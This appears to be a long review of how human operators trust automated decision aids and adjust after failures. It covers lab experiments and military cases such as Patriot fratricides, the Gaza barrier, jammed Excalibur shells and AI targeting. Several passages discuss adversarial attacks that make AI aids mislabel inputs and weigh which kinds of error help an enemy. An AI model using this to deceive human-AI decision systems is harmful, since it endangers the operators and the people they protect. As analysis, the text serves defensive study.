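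Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues re-analysed the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*. People changed mode 181 times in runs with a drop in the middle, 125 times when the drop came early and 94 times when it came late. An announcement followed each wrong turn, but only 39 of the 400 mode changes were responses to an announcement. In those 39, people reacted most slowly when the drop came early. But Kaniarasu and colleagues also mention another analysis by the team, in which people took about twice as long to give up automatic driving after a drop in the middle as after an early one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a long good run delays the reaction to a failure.

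It does give a reason for caution in using trust to predict behaviour. Among people who reacted to announcements, those who had let more of them go by trusted the robot less but spent more time letting it drive itself. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and so settled for the easier way of driving. An overloaded crew might likewise complain about their aid but keep accepting its labels.

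### Errors that people can see for themselves

In these experiments the aid failed without being attacked. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested how people respond when an attacker makes it fail. They asked 225 online workers to sort photographs of birds into nine kinds. Each person gave an answer, saw the answer of an aid that was normally 96 per cent accurate, and then gave a final answer. In the first phase, the researchers made the aid wrong on 5 of 16 photographs. For some people they chose these photographs at random, and for others they chose ones that people tend to feel sure about. In the second phase there were no attacks, and the aid was right on all ten photographs.

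People who had seen the aid fail on photographs they felt sure about relied on it less in the second phase. Their final answers matched the aid's less often (p = 0.031), even though every departure from its advice was now a mistake. They also reported somewhat less trust, but that difference could more easily have been chance (p = 0.07). How far the aid's wrong answers were from the truth made no clear difference.

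This is weak evidence. Which photographs were attacked explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance, and the measure of reliance included cases where the person had already chosen the same answer as the aid. A stricter measure is how often people switched to the aid's answer after first disagreeing with it, and this showed no significant difference. Because every participant experienced attacks, the experiment also cannot show how much the attacks reduced reliance compared with no attacks.

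Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest later test, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same pattern. In that study, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five. But it was 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, not a significant difference.

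The two results are consistent if trust after a failure depends on whether people can recognise the error, not on how easy the task is. Everyone in the diagram experiment could see which attempts had failed, whereas someone unsure of the species in the bird experiment had much less reason to think the aid was wrong. *When AI Persuades* (2026) supports this reading. When people judged an AI's answer from their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 if it was wrong and 5.76 if it was right. When they relied on their general trust in AI, their average trust was about the same for right and wrong answers.

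Feedback also makes errors visible. In four experiments, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without feedback, people followed the inaccurate chatbot at least as often as the accurate one (48 per cent against 38 per cent).

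People can also watch an error happen without recognizing it as one. Violette and colleagues scored people's bets from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The score fell by 3.4 points after the robot fumbled the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze. The score hardly moved when the robot smoothly threw away a reusable flask instead of the bottle, and many viewers counted that as a success. The evidence for a difference between kinds of failure was weak after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that operators may lose less trust in an aid that confidently gives a wrong label than in one whose screen flickers.

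### What the enemy gains from each kind of error

While the crew still trust the aid, an enemy can exploit errors they haven't noticed to get aircraft past them. Errors the crew notice can also benefit the enemy, because the crew may stop using an aid that would have helped them. The invented war shows how much each kind of error benefits the enemy, assuming the same 100 tracks appear every night.

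On the first night, the false identities get nine more hostile aircraft through than usual. When the crew switch the aid off and work by hand, they let through four more a night than they would with an accurate aid. After three nights, 12 more have got through, which is more than the original deception achieved, and the enemy has not used another false identity. The crew also label 16 more harmless aircraft as hostile each night, and may waste missiles on them or shoot down their own side.

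The kind of error that helps the enemy more depends partly on whether the trick will work again. An enemy with enough false identities for a month wants the crew to keep trusting the aid, while one with enough for only a single night gains if the crew discovers the deception and overreacts. The enemy may benefit from both errors, because a successful raid also exposes the deception.

But the two aims conflict. In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that attacks which visibly lower an aid's accuracy limit their own effect, because an attacker cannot mislead people through an aid they have stopped using. Distrust of the aid protects the crew from the next false identity, unless that identity would also fool them without the aid.

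Fan and colleagues support their case with earlier research and simulations rather than new experiments on people. They also found that only nine of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on inputs designed to fool AI dealt seriously with human questions such as trust.

### When distrust is reasonable

People often cannot know that an aid has recovered, so ignoring it is not necessarily irrational. In the bird experiment, people saw the aid get at least 5 of 16 photographs wrong, and nobody could tell from those 16 that the attacks were about to stop. It would have been sensible at that point to estimate the aid's accuracy at about 69 per cent. Greater distrust after errors on familiar birds may be sensible too, because people had better evidence that those answers were wrong.

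Operators have more reason to distrust an aid after it fails in war than in peacetime. A fault is unlikely to recur right after engineers replace the broken part, but an enemy whose trick has just worked has good reason to use it again until someone finds a remedy. Ukrainian gunners who stopped using the satellite-guided Excalibur shell under Russian jamming were therefore not obviously making a mistake.

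Whether the invented crew should switch off their aid depends on how likely another attack is and how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the chance of another disguised raid on a given night, and suppose that missing a hostile aircraft is c times as harmful as giving a false alarm. With the aid on, and every label accepted, the crew miss 2 + 9p hostile aircraft on average and give three false alarms. By hand, they miss six and give 19. Working by hand is therefore better only if:

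p > (4c + 16) / 9c

| Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm (c) | Chance of another attack above which the crew should work by hand |
|---|---|
| 3 | They should always use the aid |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 53% |

The limit never falls below 44 per cent, however harmful a miss is. On the second night, another attack may well be more likely than that, so switching off the aid could be a reasonable decision that happens to turn out badly. Switching it off would be much harder to justify two weeks later, after a run of ordinary nights and a software update. The earlier calculations showed lower limits for a heavy general attack.

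The crew could also distrust only the aid's "harmless" labels, since the false identities gave no new reason to doubt its "hostile" ones. On the first night, if the crew had accepted the "hostile" labels and sorted everything else by hand, they would have missed about three hostile aircraft instead of 11, but given about 21 false alarms instead of three. This assumes that the false identities do not mislead the crew and that the crew's own errors are unrelated to the aid's. This approach would be better only if a miss is more than about twice as harmful as a false alarm and the crew has time for the extra work.

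All of this requires people to judge whether the enemy caused the failure, and they may be bad at that. Jones and colleagues asked people why their chatbot had been wrong. People whose chatbot was always wrong rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate deception (5.9) almost equally as explanations, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. A crew at war has more reason to suspect an enemy, but may have no better way to distinguish deception from a malfunction.

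An explanation from outside could help and might also restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust in a robot fell sharply after the robot broke that trust. By the end, average trust had recovered to 7.89 among people who heard the robot explain itself and to 6.21 among those who did not. But a crew who hear that engineers have dealt with the false identities will probably trust their aid sooner whether or not the enemy has another trick ready.

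## Cases from war: Patriot, the Gaza barrier, Excalibur and recent AI targeting tools

Unlike the people in the experiments, soldiers may have relied on a system for years, and its mistakes can kill people. Five recent cases show what soldiers and their commanders did when an automated system failed or might have failed. For each, it helps to ask what record had built trust in the system, what changed, how soon the operators knew, and how they responded.

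Cases are in some ways weaker evidence than experiments. A laboratory can compare people who have a failing aid with people who have a sound one, but the invasion of Iraq offers no comparison group of crews who had learned to be suspicious. Investigators also know how events ended, which makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. Armies mostly investigate disasters, and rarely hold an inquiry when a crew catches its aid's mistake in time, so inquiries can't show how often trust goes wrong. But unlike experiments on students, cases can show how a whole organisation comes to depend on a machine.

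### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. No enemy had interfered with the system. Patriot tracks and classifies whatever its radar picks up. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

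In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how the US Army came to trust the system's automatic mode. The designers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and many more chances to misidentify one. Early studies suggested that the software performed poorly in ambiguous cases, so when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

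In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. According to Hawley, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot, grew complacent, and began to trust the automatic mode more than it should have. It then reduced crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

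Even Patriot's success in 1991 is disputed. Hawley takes no position on how many Scuds it stopped, but RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence think tank, calls Patriot's performance unsatisfactory. If that is right, the Army's trust in the system came partly from successes that had not happened.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system's software. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reached the same conclusion. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

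The sky over Iraq was very different from the one the Patriot crews had trained for. In 30 days, they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

A rough calculation shows how misleading a good average can be. If the batteries observed friendly aircraft a million times and made two fatal mistakes, they avoided a fatal mistake 99.9998 per cent of the time. But they fired at only 11 targets, and two of those were friendly aircraft, so they were wrong 18 per cent of the time when they fired. A crew could be right to think that the system almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, and still need to be very suspicious when it reports a missile.

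### Two shootdowns in eleven days

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded request for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

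The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the airmen no warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover types from all over the world, so a descending Tornado fitted the definition.

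The crew had some check on the label, since they knew the aircraft had failed to identify itself. But the missing reply was also one of the things the software used to classify the track, so it added little support for the label, although it may have felt like confirmation. The inquiry thought the software would probably have changed the label if the crew had waited for the aircraft to change course. Their training had taught them to react quickly and engage early, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

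The Defense Science Board said that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the board was puzzled why nobody had fixed it. The exercises had not revealed the combination of conditions that killed the airmen, but they had revealed one of the main ones.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before it fired again. According to Hawley, they left the software in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the battery under him was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit an F/A-18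 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

The officer either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do. The commanders had become more suspicious within 11 days of the first accident, but their suspicion did not save White because their improvised safeguard depended on people remembering exactly how the automation would behave.

It is unclear when the crews learned that the system had been wrong. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down White knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

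This looks like disuse by a whole force. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine interceptions of Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, which means the Air Force gave up a defence that had just worked well against the threat it was built for. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the decision did no harm. But the Air Force had no quick way to make the system safe for its own pilots, and with few Iraqi missiles coming, keeping it from firing may have been the better choice.

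### How much of this was trust?

Hawley thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command's investigation of the Tornado shootdown largely supports this view. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed existing procedures. The F/A-18 investigation, however, found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary did not explain how. An Army board also wanted to reprimand the officer at battalion headquarters for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley considers hindsight.

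Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he warned the Army against the automatic mode in 1992 and it ignored him. The warning does show that he saw the problem before the shootdowns, but one good prediction does not show how much of the harm came from trust. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors and counted training and firing doctrine together as only one of them. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases, emphasizes how the armed forces buy systems and develop their software.

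A more suspicious crew might also have fired at the Tornado. The crew had a minute to decide, a poor radio link, an aircraft that did not reply to identification signals, and a symbol indicating that they were about to be hit. A second source of information that did not depend on that reply would have helped them most.

By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, and its instructors were teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

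### The Gaza barrier

Patriot operators trusted a system that their superiors had told them to trust. At the Gaza border, the operators knew about many of the system's faults, and most of the misplaced trust was higher in the chain of command.

Israel had surrounded Gaza with fences and underground defences, monitored by cameras and other sensors and covered by remote-controlled guns. The Conversation's *How Israel underestimated Hamas's intelligence capabilities* says that people saw the border as a leading example of how sensors and machine learning could reduce the need for human guards. Soldiers watched the camera pictures themselves, so much of the system was not strictly an aid, but the army relied on it in much the same way.

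The army's own inquiries concluded that confidence in the barrier had led the army to post fewer troops along the border, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The regional command had planned for a worst case of about 70 attackers crossing at two places, but around 5,000 crossed on 7 October 2023. Israel's internal security service also found that Israel had overestimated how fortified the barrier was (Michigan Public, 2025).

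The soldiers who used the equipment had less reason for confidence. In *IDF surveillance troops testify to glitches, neglect, no warfare training*, Sokol reports a former surveillance soldier's testimony about broken cameras and malfunctioning observation balloons. BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas* adds that the balloon at the Nahal Oz base was one of three out of action on the morning the base fell. The army had planned to repair it the next day, and the father of one of the balloon's crew said that nobody had been worried.

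The experiments do not measure the kind of reliance seen at the Gaza barrier. In the laboratory, the person who trusts the aid also decides whether to check it. At Gaza, planners decided how many soldiers the barrier could replace, and the lookouts had to work under that decision. Asking the lookouts how much they trusted their cameras would therefore have revealed little about how heavily Israel was relying on the cameras.

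Hamas also shaped what the lookouts regarded as normal. Its fighters had operated in plain sight of the cameras for weeks, and Israel Ziv, a former head of operations in the Israeli army, believes this was deliberate. A surviving lookout, whom the BBC calls Sharon, saw fighters moving about early that morning and thought it was routine. The Germans had used jamming in a similar way before their ships went through the English Channel in 1942.

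### What the lookouts saw

At Nahal Oz, the lookouts saw the attack coming before their screens failed, although people often say the attack began by disabling Israel's surveillance. It did begin that way in some places. Israel National News' *October 7 invasion* reports an army finding that drones disabled observation systems, and The Conversation says drones also hit communication towers and remote-controlled machine guns.

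Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* gives a timeline from the army's inquiry. The rockets started at 6:29. At 6:31 a lookout saw the first group of attackers before they had broken through the fence, and immediately reported them. Two minutes later another lookout reported an explosion at the fence. By 6:42 the lookouts' commander had told all the forces in the area where the attackers and Israeli units were. Screens in the control room went dark as gunmen shot the cameras, and an officer tried to fire at the attackers with a remote-controlled weapon.

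The lookouts therefore knew within minutes that something was wrong, without having to work it out from a string of bad results. They kept reporting by radio, but very few people could act on their reports. The base had about half its weekday strength, with 81 fighters among its 162 soldiers and one sentry on guard. Nobody had ever practised defending it against an attack.

Some of the soldiers who heard the reports did not understand them. One followed the lookouts' directions to the fence, still assuming it was a drill. Two tank crews killed several attackers at the base, then drove on towards the border because they had learned in training that the enemy would be in Gaza. The army lost 53 soldiers at Nahal Oz, including 16 lookouts.

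More senior commanders took longer to understand what was happening. The chief of staff first asked the division commander about a possible tunnel, although Hamas did not use tunnels in the assault. Zitun reports that the division responsible for Gaza collapsed within hours and that military leaders did not immediately realise it. The New York Times reports that attackers destroyed the communications servers at several bases, which made it harder for the defenders to see who was coming and to call for help.

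In the simple model used earlier, people can limit the damage from a failing aid by going back to their own judgement. At Gaza, relying on the barrier had also removed much of what the army could have fallen back on. A lookout who stopped trusting her cameras at 6:40 could do nothing useful about it. Doubts about the barrier would have been useful years earlier, when planners were deciding how many soldiers to leave on the border.

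However, trust in the barrier may not have been the main reason so few soldiers guarded the border. Israeli intelligence also believed that Hamas did not want a large war, and that belief alone could have led the army to post few soldiers there. The inquiries give both explanations but no way to tell how much each mattered. The army was also investigating itself, its findings are known mostly through press accounts, and the Israeli government has blocked an independent state commission.

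The BBC found that soldiers from several units at Nahal Oz had noticed suspicious activity before the attack. This makes it hard to accept as it stands an inquiry's finding, reported by Zitun, that nobody, even at the lowest level, had seen any sign of the attack in advance. The soldiers may not have recognised the activity as preparation for an invasion, but an inquiry that looks only for people who predicted the invasion will miss those who noticed something odd.

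### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

The best evidence that people can abandon a failing system quickly comes from Ukrainian gunners using Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation. Excalibur is a weapon rather than an aid, but gunners choose between it and ordinary shells each time they fire, and they can sometimes see whether they hit.

In early 2023, more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments described by The Washington Post. Over the next several months the share fell below 10 per cent. The assessments attributed the drop to Russian jamming of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Satellite signals are very weak after travelling some 20,000 kilometres to Earth. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* explains that a transmitter on the ground can therefore drown them out, and that one Russian model has a range of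 up to 30 kilometres.

Another widely repeated figure is a much steeper fall, from 70 to 6 per cent in about six weeks. It comes from a written statement to the US Congress in March 2024 by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The two accounts give roughly similar figures for the shells' final performance, but differ on how well they started and how fast they declined. They may describe different units or periods.

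The exact figures are doubtful. The Ukrainian assessments relied on people seeing where the shells landed, but gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period, and many of those landed unobserved. If observers had seen only 20 of the later shells land and one had hit, the observed hit rate would be 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere up to about 25 per cent. Even 25 per cent would be a large decline from the earlier rate of more than half.

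Anyone who sees the results can easily notice a decline this large. The perfect observer from the earlier calculations would need to see the results of about 13 shells to be confident of a fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and about five for a fall from 70 to 6 per cent.

Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur even before the United States stopped sending it. The misses may not have been the only reason, because the assessments also cite the time needed for the shells' special calculations and programming. But the shells presumably took just as much work in early 2023, when gunners were using them successfully. Most likely, gunners were no longer willing to do the extra work once the shells stopped hitting their targets.

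So misplaced trust does not always last, but the gunners' situation made theirs easier to correct. They had a simple alternative ready and had used Excalibur in this war for a fairly short time. A miss also meant the shell had failed at the one thing they wanted it to do. The hypothetical air-defence crew, by contrast, may get no sign that a "harmless" label was wrong until a bomb falls.

It is less clear whether the gunners were right to give up on the guided shell. Even one that hits one time in ten may be better than an ordinary shell at long range, but it is less useful if the crew could fire several ordinary shells in the time it takes to prepare a guided one. The Washington Post gives no comparable hit rate for ordinary shells.

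William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that when a new weapon disappoints soldiers, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside." He did not name the weapon. If soldiers follow that rule, they will also throw away some useful weapons, because one that hits half the time will miss its first three shots in one case out of eight.

Ukraine kept using some of the weapons that Russia jammed. JDAM guidance kits, which turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, arrived in February 2023. Within weeks the bombs began to miss, some by as much as three-quarters of a mile. The United States supplied improved systems in May. The hit rate fell again over the summer as Russia stepped up its jamming, but Ukraine kept using the bombs, and the rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year.

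The Ukrainians became more selective in using HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. One senior official told the Post that jamming had made its rockets completely ineffective, but Kyiv still regarded them as useful. Jamming could make them miss by 50 feet or more, enough for a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge to land in the water. Ukrainian forces sometimes used drones to destroy the jammers before firing. They had learned when the rockets were likely to work, as well as how often, which is what Lee and See mean by specific trust.

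Russia jammed in earnest throughout and improved its methods as new weapons arrived, so these cases also differ from one in which an enemy keeps a perfect countermeasure hidden until war. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that were working well to become less effective within a year. An operator in such a war has to learn from a record that goes out of date every few months.

### Ukraine's ballistic missile interceptions

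Press reports in autumn 2025 again described a sudden fall in Patriot's reliability. Ukraine intercepted 37 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles in August and only 6 per cent in September, according to a Financial Times analysis described in The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses*. The figures came from Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group in London.

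RUSI used a different compilation and got a different picture. Its percentages, rounded down, are these:

| Period | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | 939 | 227 | 24% |
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 15% |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 17% |

The two sets of figures cannot both be right about the same missiles. Tyshchenko (2025), in *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*, says that in the Financial Times analysis the rate improved over the summer to 37 per cent in August. September's rate was only 6 per cent, so if June and July were lower than August, the average for the four months must be below 37 per cent, yet RUSI's figure for the same period is 37.4 per cent. One reason may be that they count different types of missile. RUSI's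 figure covers the Russian Iskander and the North Korean KN-23, while the Financial Times reported changes to the Iskander and the air-launched Kinzhal.

Monthly averages are also a poor guide because a few attacks account for most of the interceptions. RUSI counted 50 attacks from June to September. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of them, while six others accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. If attacks like those six occur at random, a month with 12 attacks has about a one in five chance of including none, and its interception rate will be very low even if nothing has changed. Some of September's fall could therefore be due to chance.

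A missile that gets through does not always mean that Patriot failed, because Ukraine had only six batteries and many missiles were aimed at places that none of them protected. But RUSI found a downward trend since about 2024 even where a Patriot was known to be present, with a brief recovery in mid-2025.

There is also some direct evidence that Russia had changed its missiles. A Western official told the Financial Times that the first sign was falling interception rates, followed by a pattern of missiles behaving unpredictably just before impact. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russian missiles could now change course and manoeuvre, and described two poor interception results from June and July, well before the drop in September.

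RUSI considered three explanations but did not reach a firm conclusion. Russia might be firing the missiles on a steeper path, which makes them faster as they come down. Doubling a missile's speed quadruples the force it can use to turn. Russia might also have improved the decoys the missiles release, which would fit reports of new software. Or it might be overwhelming the defences by firing many weapons together, but RUSI found this unconvincing because Ukraine seems to do better when Russia fires more Iskanders at once.

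None of these figures measures how much the Patriot crews trusted their system, and the public accounts do not describe any change in how they used it. The crews may have had little choice, since Patriot works in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, according to Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force. Nobody can calculate by hand where an interceptor should meet a missile swerving at several times the speed of sound. Using a system that stops one missile in 17 is still better than using nothing, unless the crew needs to save the interceptors for easier targets.

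The poor results continued into October. On the 29th, Russia fired nine ballistic missiles as part of a much larger attack, and Ukraine intercepted none of them. But it had stopped six out of 11 a week earlier, so a crew's trust in the system would have swung widely if it rested only on the latest night's results.

### AI targeting tools in the war with Iran

The newest cases are the hardest to judge. Kahn and colleagues describe how US commanders used AI to speed up targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with such tools (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on an Iranian school had already drawn critical attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, but that does not establish that an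 AI tool selected the school, let alone that an enemy had misled one.

These accounts are about speed and human control. They do not establish how accurate the tools were before the war, whether that accuracy changed during it, how often officers rejected the tools' recommendations, or whether Iran tried to interfere with the tools. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether American officers trusted the tools too much, too little or about the right amount.

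A lack of reports of interference would be weak evidence that none took place. If Iran had fooled a tool with decoys, it would have reason to keep quiet and use them again, and the United States would have reason not to confirm that they had worked. The officers involved might not know, because a target list that includes a few decoys or leaves out a few real launchers looks like any other list to the person approving it. Investigators could find the errors later by comparing the list with what was on the ground, but they would need access to the sites and a reason to look.

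## Training and testing: whether exercises can supply the missing experience

By 2017, Patriot instructors were teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Experiments suggest that such lessons work better when trainees also see their aid fail, but that people mostly learn to catch the kind of failure they have seen. An armed force therefore has to guess how an enemy will attack before it can train its crews for the attack. It also has to decide how much of an attack to show them, because realistic attacks in exercises have drawbacks.

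### Putting failures into training

Much of the evidence comes from one simulation, in which people supervise a spacecraft's life-support system. Valves stick or leak, and sensors break. An aid sounds an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. People can check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels and gas flows, but this takes time away from two small extra jobs. The aid can fail by missing a fault or identifying the wrong one.

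In an early experiment of this kind, some of the 24 participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the errors later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. But they seemed no more watchful than the others while the aid was silent.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite failure on 23 engineering students. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure those students knew about the misses. In a 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

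| | Only warned | Saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who saw the aid miss faults in training were much better at catching the first missed fault in the test, but no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. The groups were tiny (18 per cent is two people out of 11), so the exact percentages mean little. Students who had only heard a warning caught up after one missed fault in the test. The training therefore replaced about one experience of a missed fault, which matters a lot if the first one would otherwise come during an air raid.

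A later experiment left a week between training and test. Its 45 participants trained with an aid that was perfect, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and all of them encountered both kinds of failure in the test. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to follow wrong diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

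For the invented air-defence crew, a bomber that the aid labels harmless is like a wrong diagnosis, because the crew can see the track and could check the label, while a bomber that never appears on the screen is like a missed fault. Drills in which aircraft vanish from the screen might therefore do little to make the crew question a false "harmless" label.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the most encouraging result. The experimenters gave 88 engineering students an aid that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student approved it. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had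 not. The experimenters had told all 88 to check the aid's diagnoses, so the warning alone was less effective than the warning combined with experience of one error.

Seeing the aid make an early error changed the students' behaviour for longer than it changed their opinion of the aid. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But over two hours, they kept checking about 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen the error. An exercise with this effect would be useful to an army, because its crews would trust the aid and still check it.

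Checking did not always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at, and three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who followed it went through the readings at their normal pace. A rule that crews must open the flight plan before accepting a label may therefore get them to open it without making them read it carefully enough to catch an error.

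The length of the aid's good record made no clear difference. Among students who had never seen it fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. If a longer run of success made people more complacent, the second number should have been higher, but the groups were too small to rule out such an effect.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, is much more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The experiments do not really contradict this, since some people made errors after every kind of training. They also probably overstate the benefit of training, because people were tested in the same simulation and on the same kind of failure they had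 already met.

### A training record that made little difference

If a good peacetime record makes crews check too little when war begins, people who train with a perfect system should cope badly when it becomes unreliable. One experiment tested a similar prediction and found little support for it.

Forty people trained for three hours on a simulated process plant. During training, the automation was always right for some and right half the time for others. In the two-and-a-half-hour test that followed, it was either always right or right 60 per cent of the time. People could choose among six levels of automation, which differed in how much of the job they took over. Most chose a level that did most of the work but left the decisions to them, and they seldom changed it.

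Experience in training had no strong effect on people's performance or complacency. The reliability of the system they were using mattered more. People performed worse and were less confident in themselves when it was unreliable, and they became complacent when it was reliable.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that peacetime experience determines how people behave in wartime. It also suggests that difficult training will not make crews permanently careful, because some of these people had spent three hours with a system that was wrong half the time, and it had little lasting effect on them.

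The result should be good evidence about failures that are frequent and easy to see. Operators soon notice when a system is wrong four times in ten, and the Ukrainian gunners who gave up on Excalibur also adapted to a large, visible drop in accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about the first hours of an attack. If the four groups were equal in size, only ten people moved from the perfect system to the 60 per cent one, and ten others moved to it from the 50 per cent one. A comparison that small has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations.

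Results for a whole session can also hide a bad start. In the earlier delta-rule example, a crew under heavy attack took about nine tracks to stop relying on their aid and made three extra errors in that time. Over 100 tracks, those errors lower accuracy by only three percentage points, a difference that an experiment with ten people in each group would almost certainly miss. But if the enemy sends its most important aircraft first, the attack may succeed within those nine tracks.

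Peacetime experience may therefore delay people's adjustment to a failing aid without preventing it. It is unknown how long the delay would last after years of good service rather than three hours. A selective attack would also be a much smaller change for people to adjust to than the fall to 60 per cent accuracy.

### Trust tied to conditions

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), in *Trust in Decision Aids*, proposed training users to judge when an aid is likely to be right. They argued that the main problem is that people misjudge the conditions in which an aid does well or badly, rather than trusting it too much or too little overall. In their model, trust is an estimate of how likely the aid is to be right, given what the user knows about the case. A crew trained this way might expect the aid to be almost always right about airliners on filed routes but much less reliable about low,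 fast aircraft near the border, rather than applying a single figure of 95 per cent to every case.

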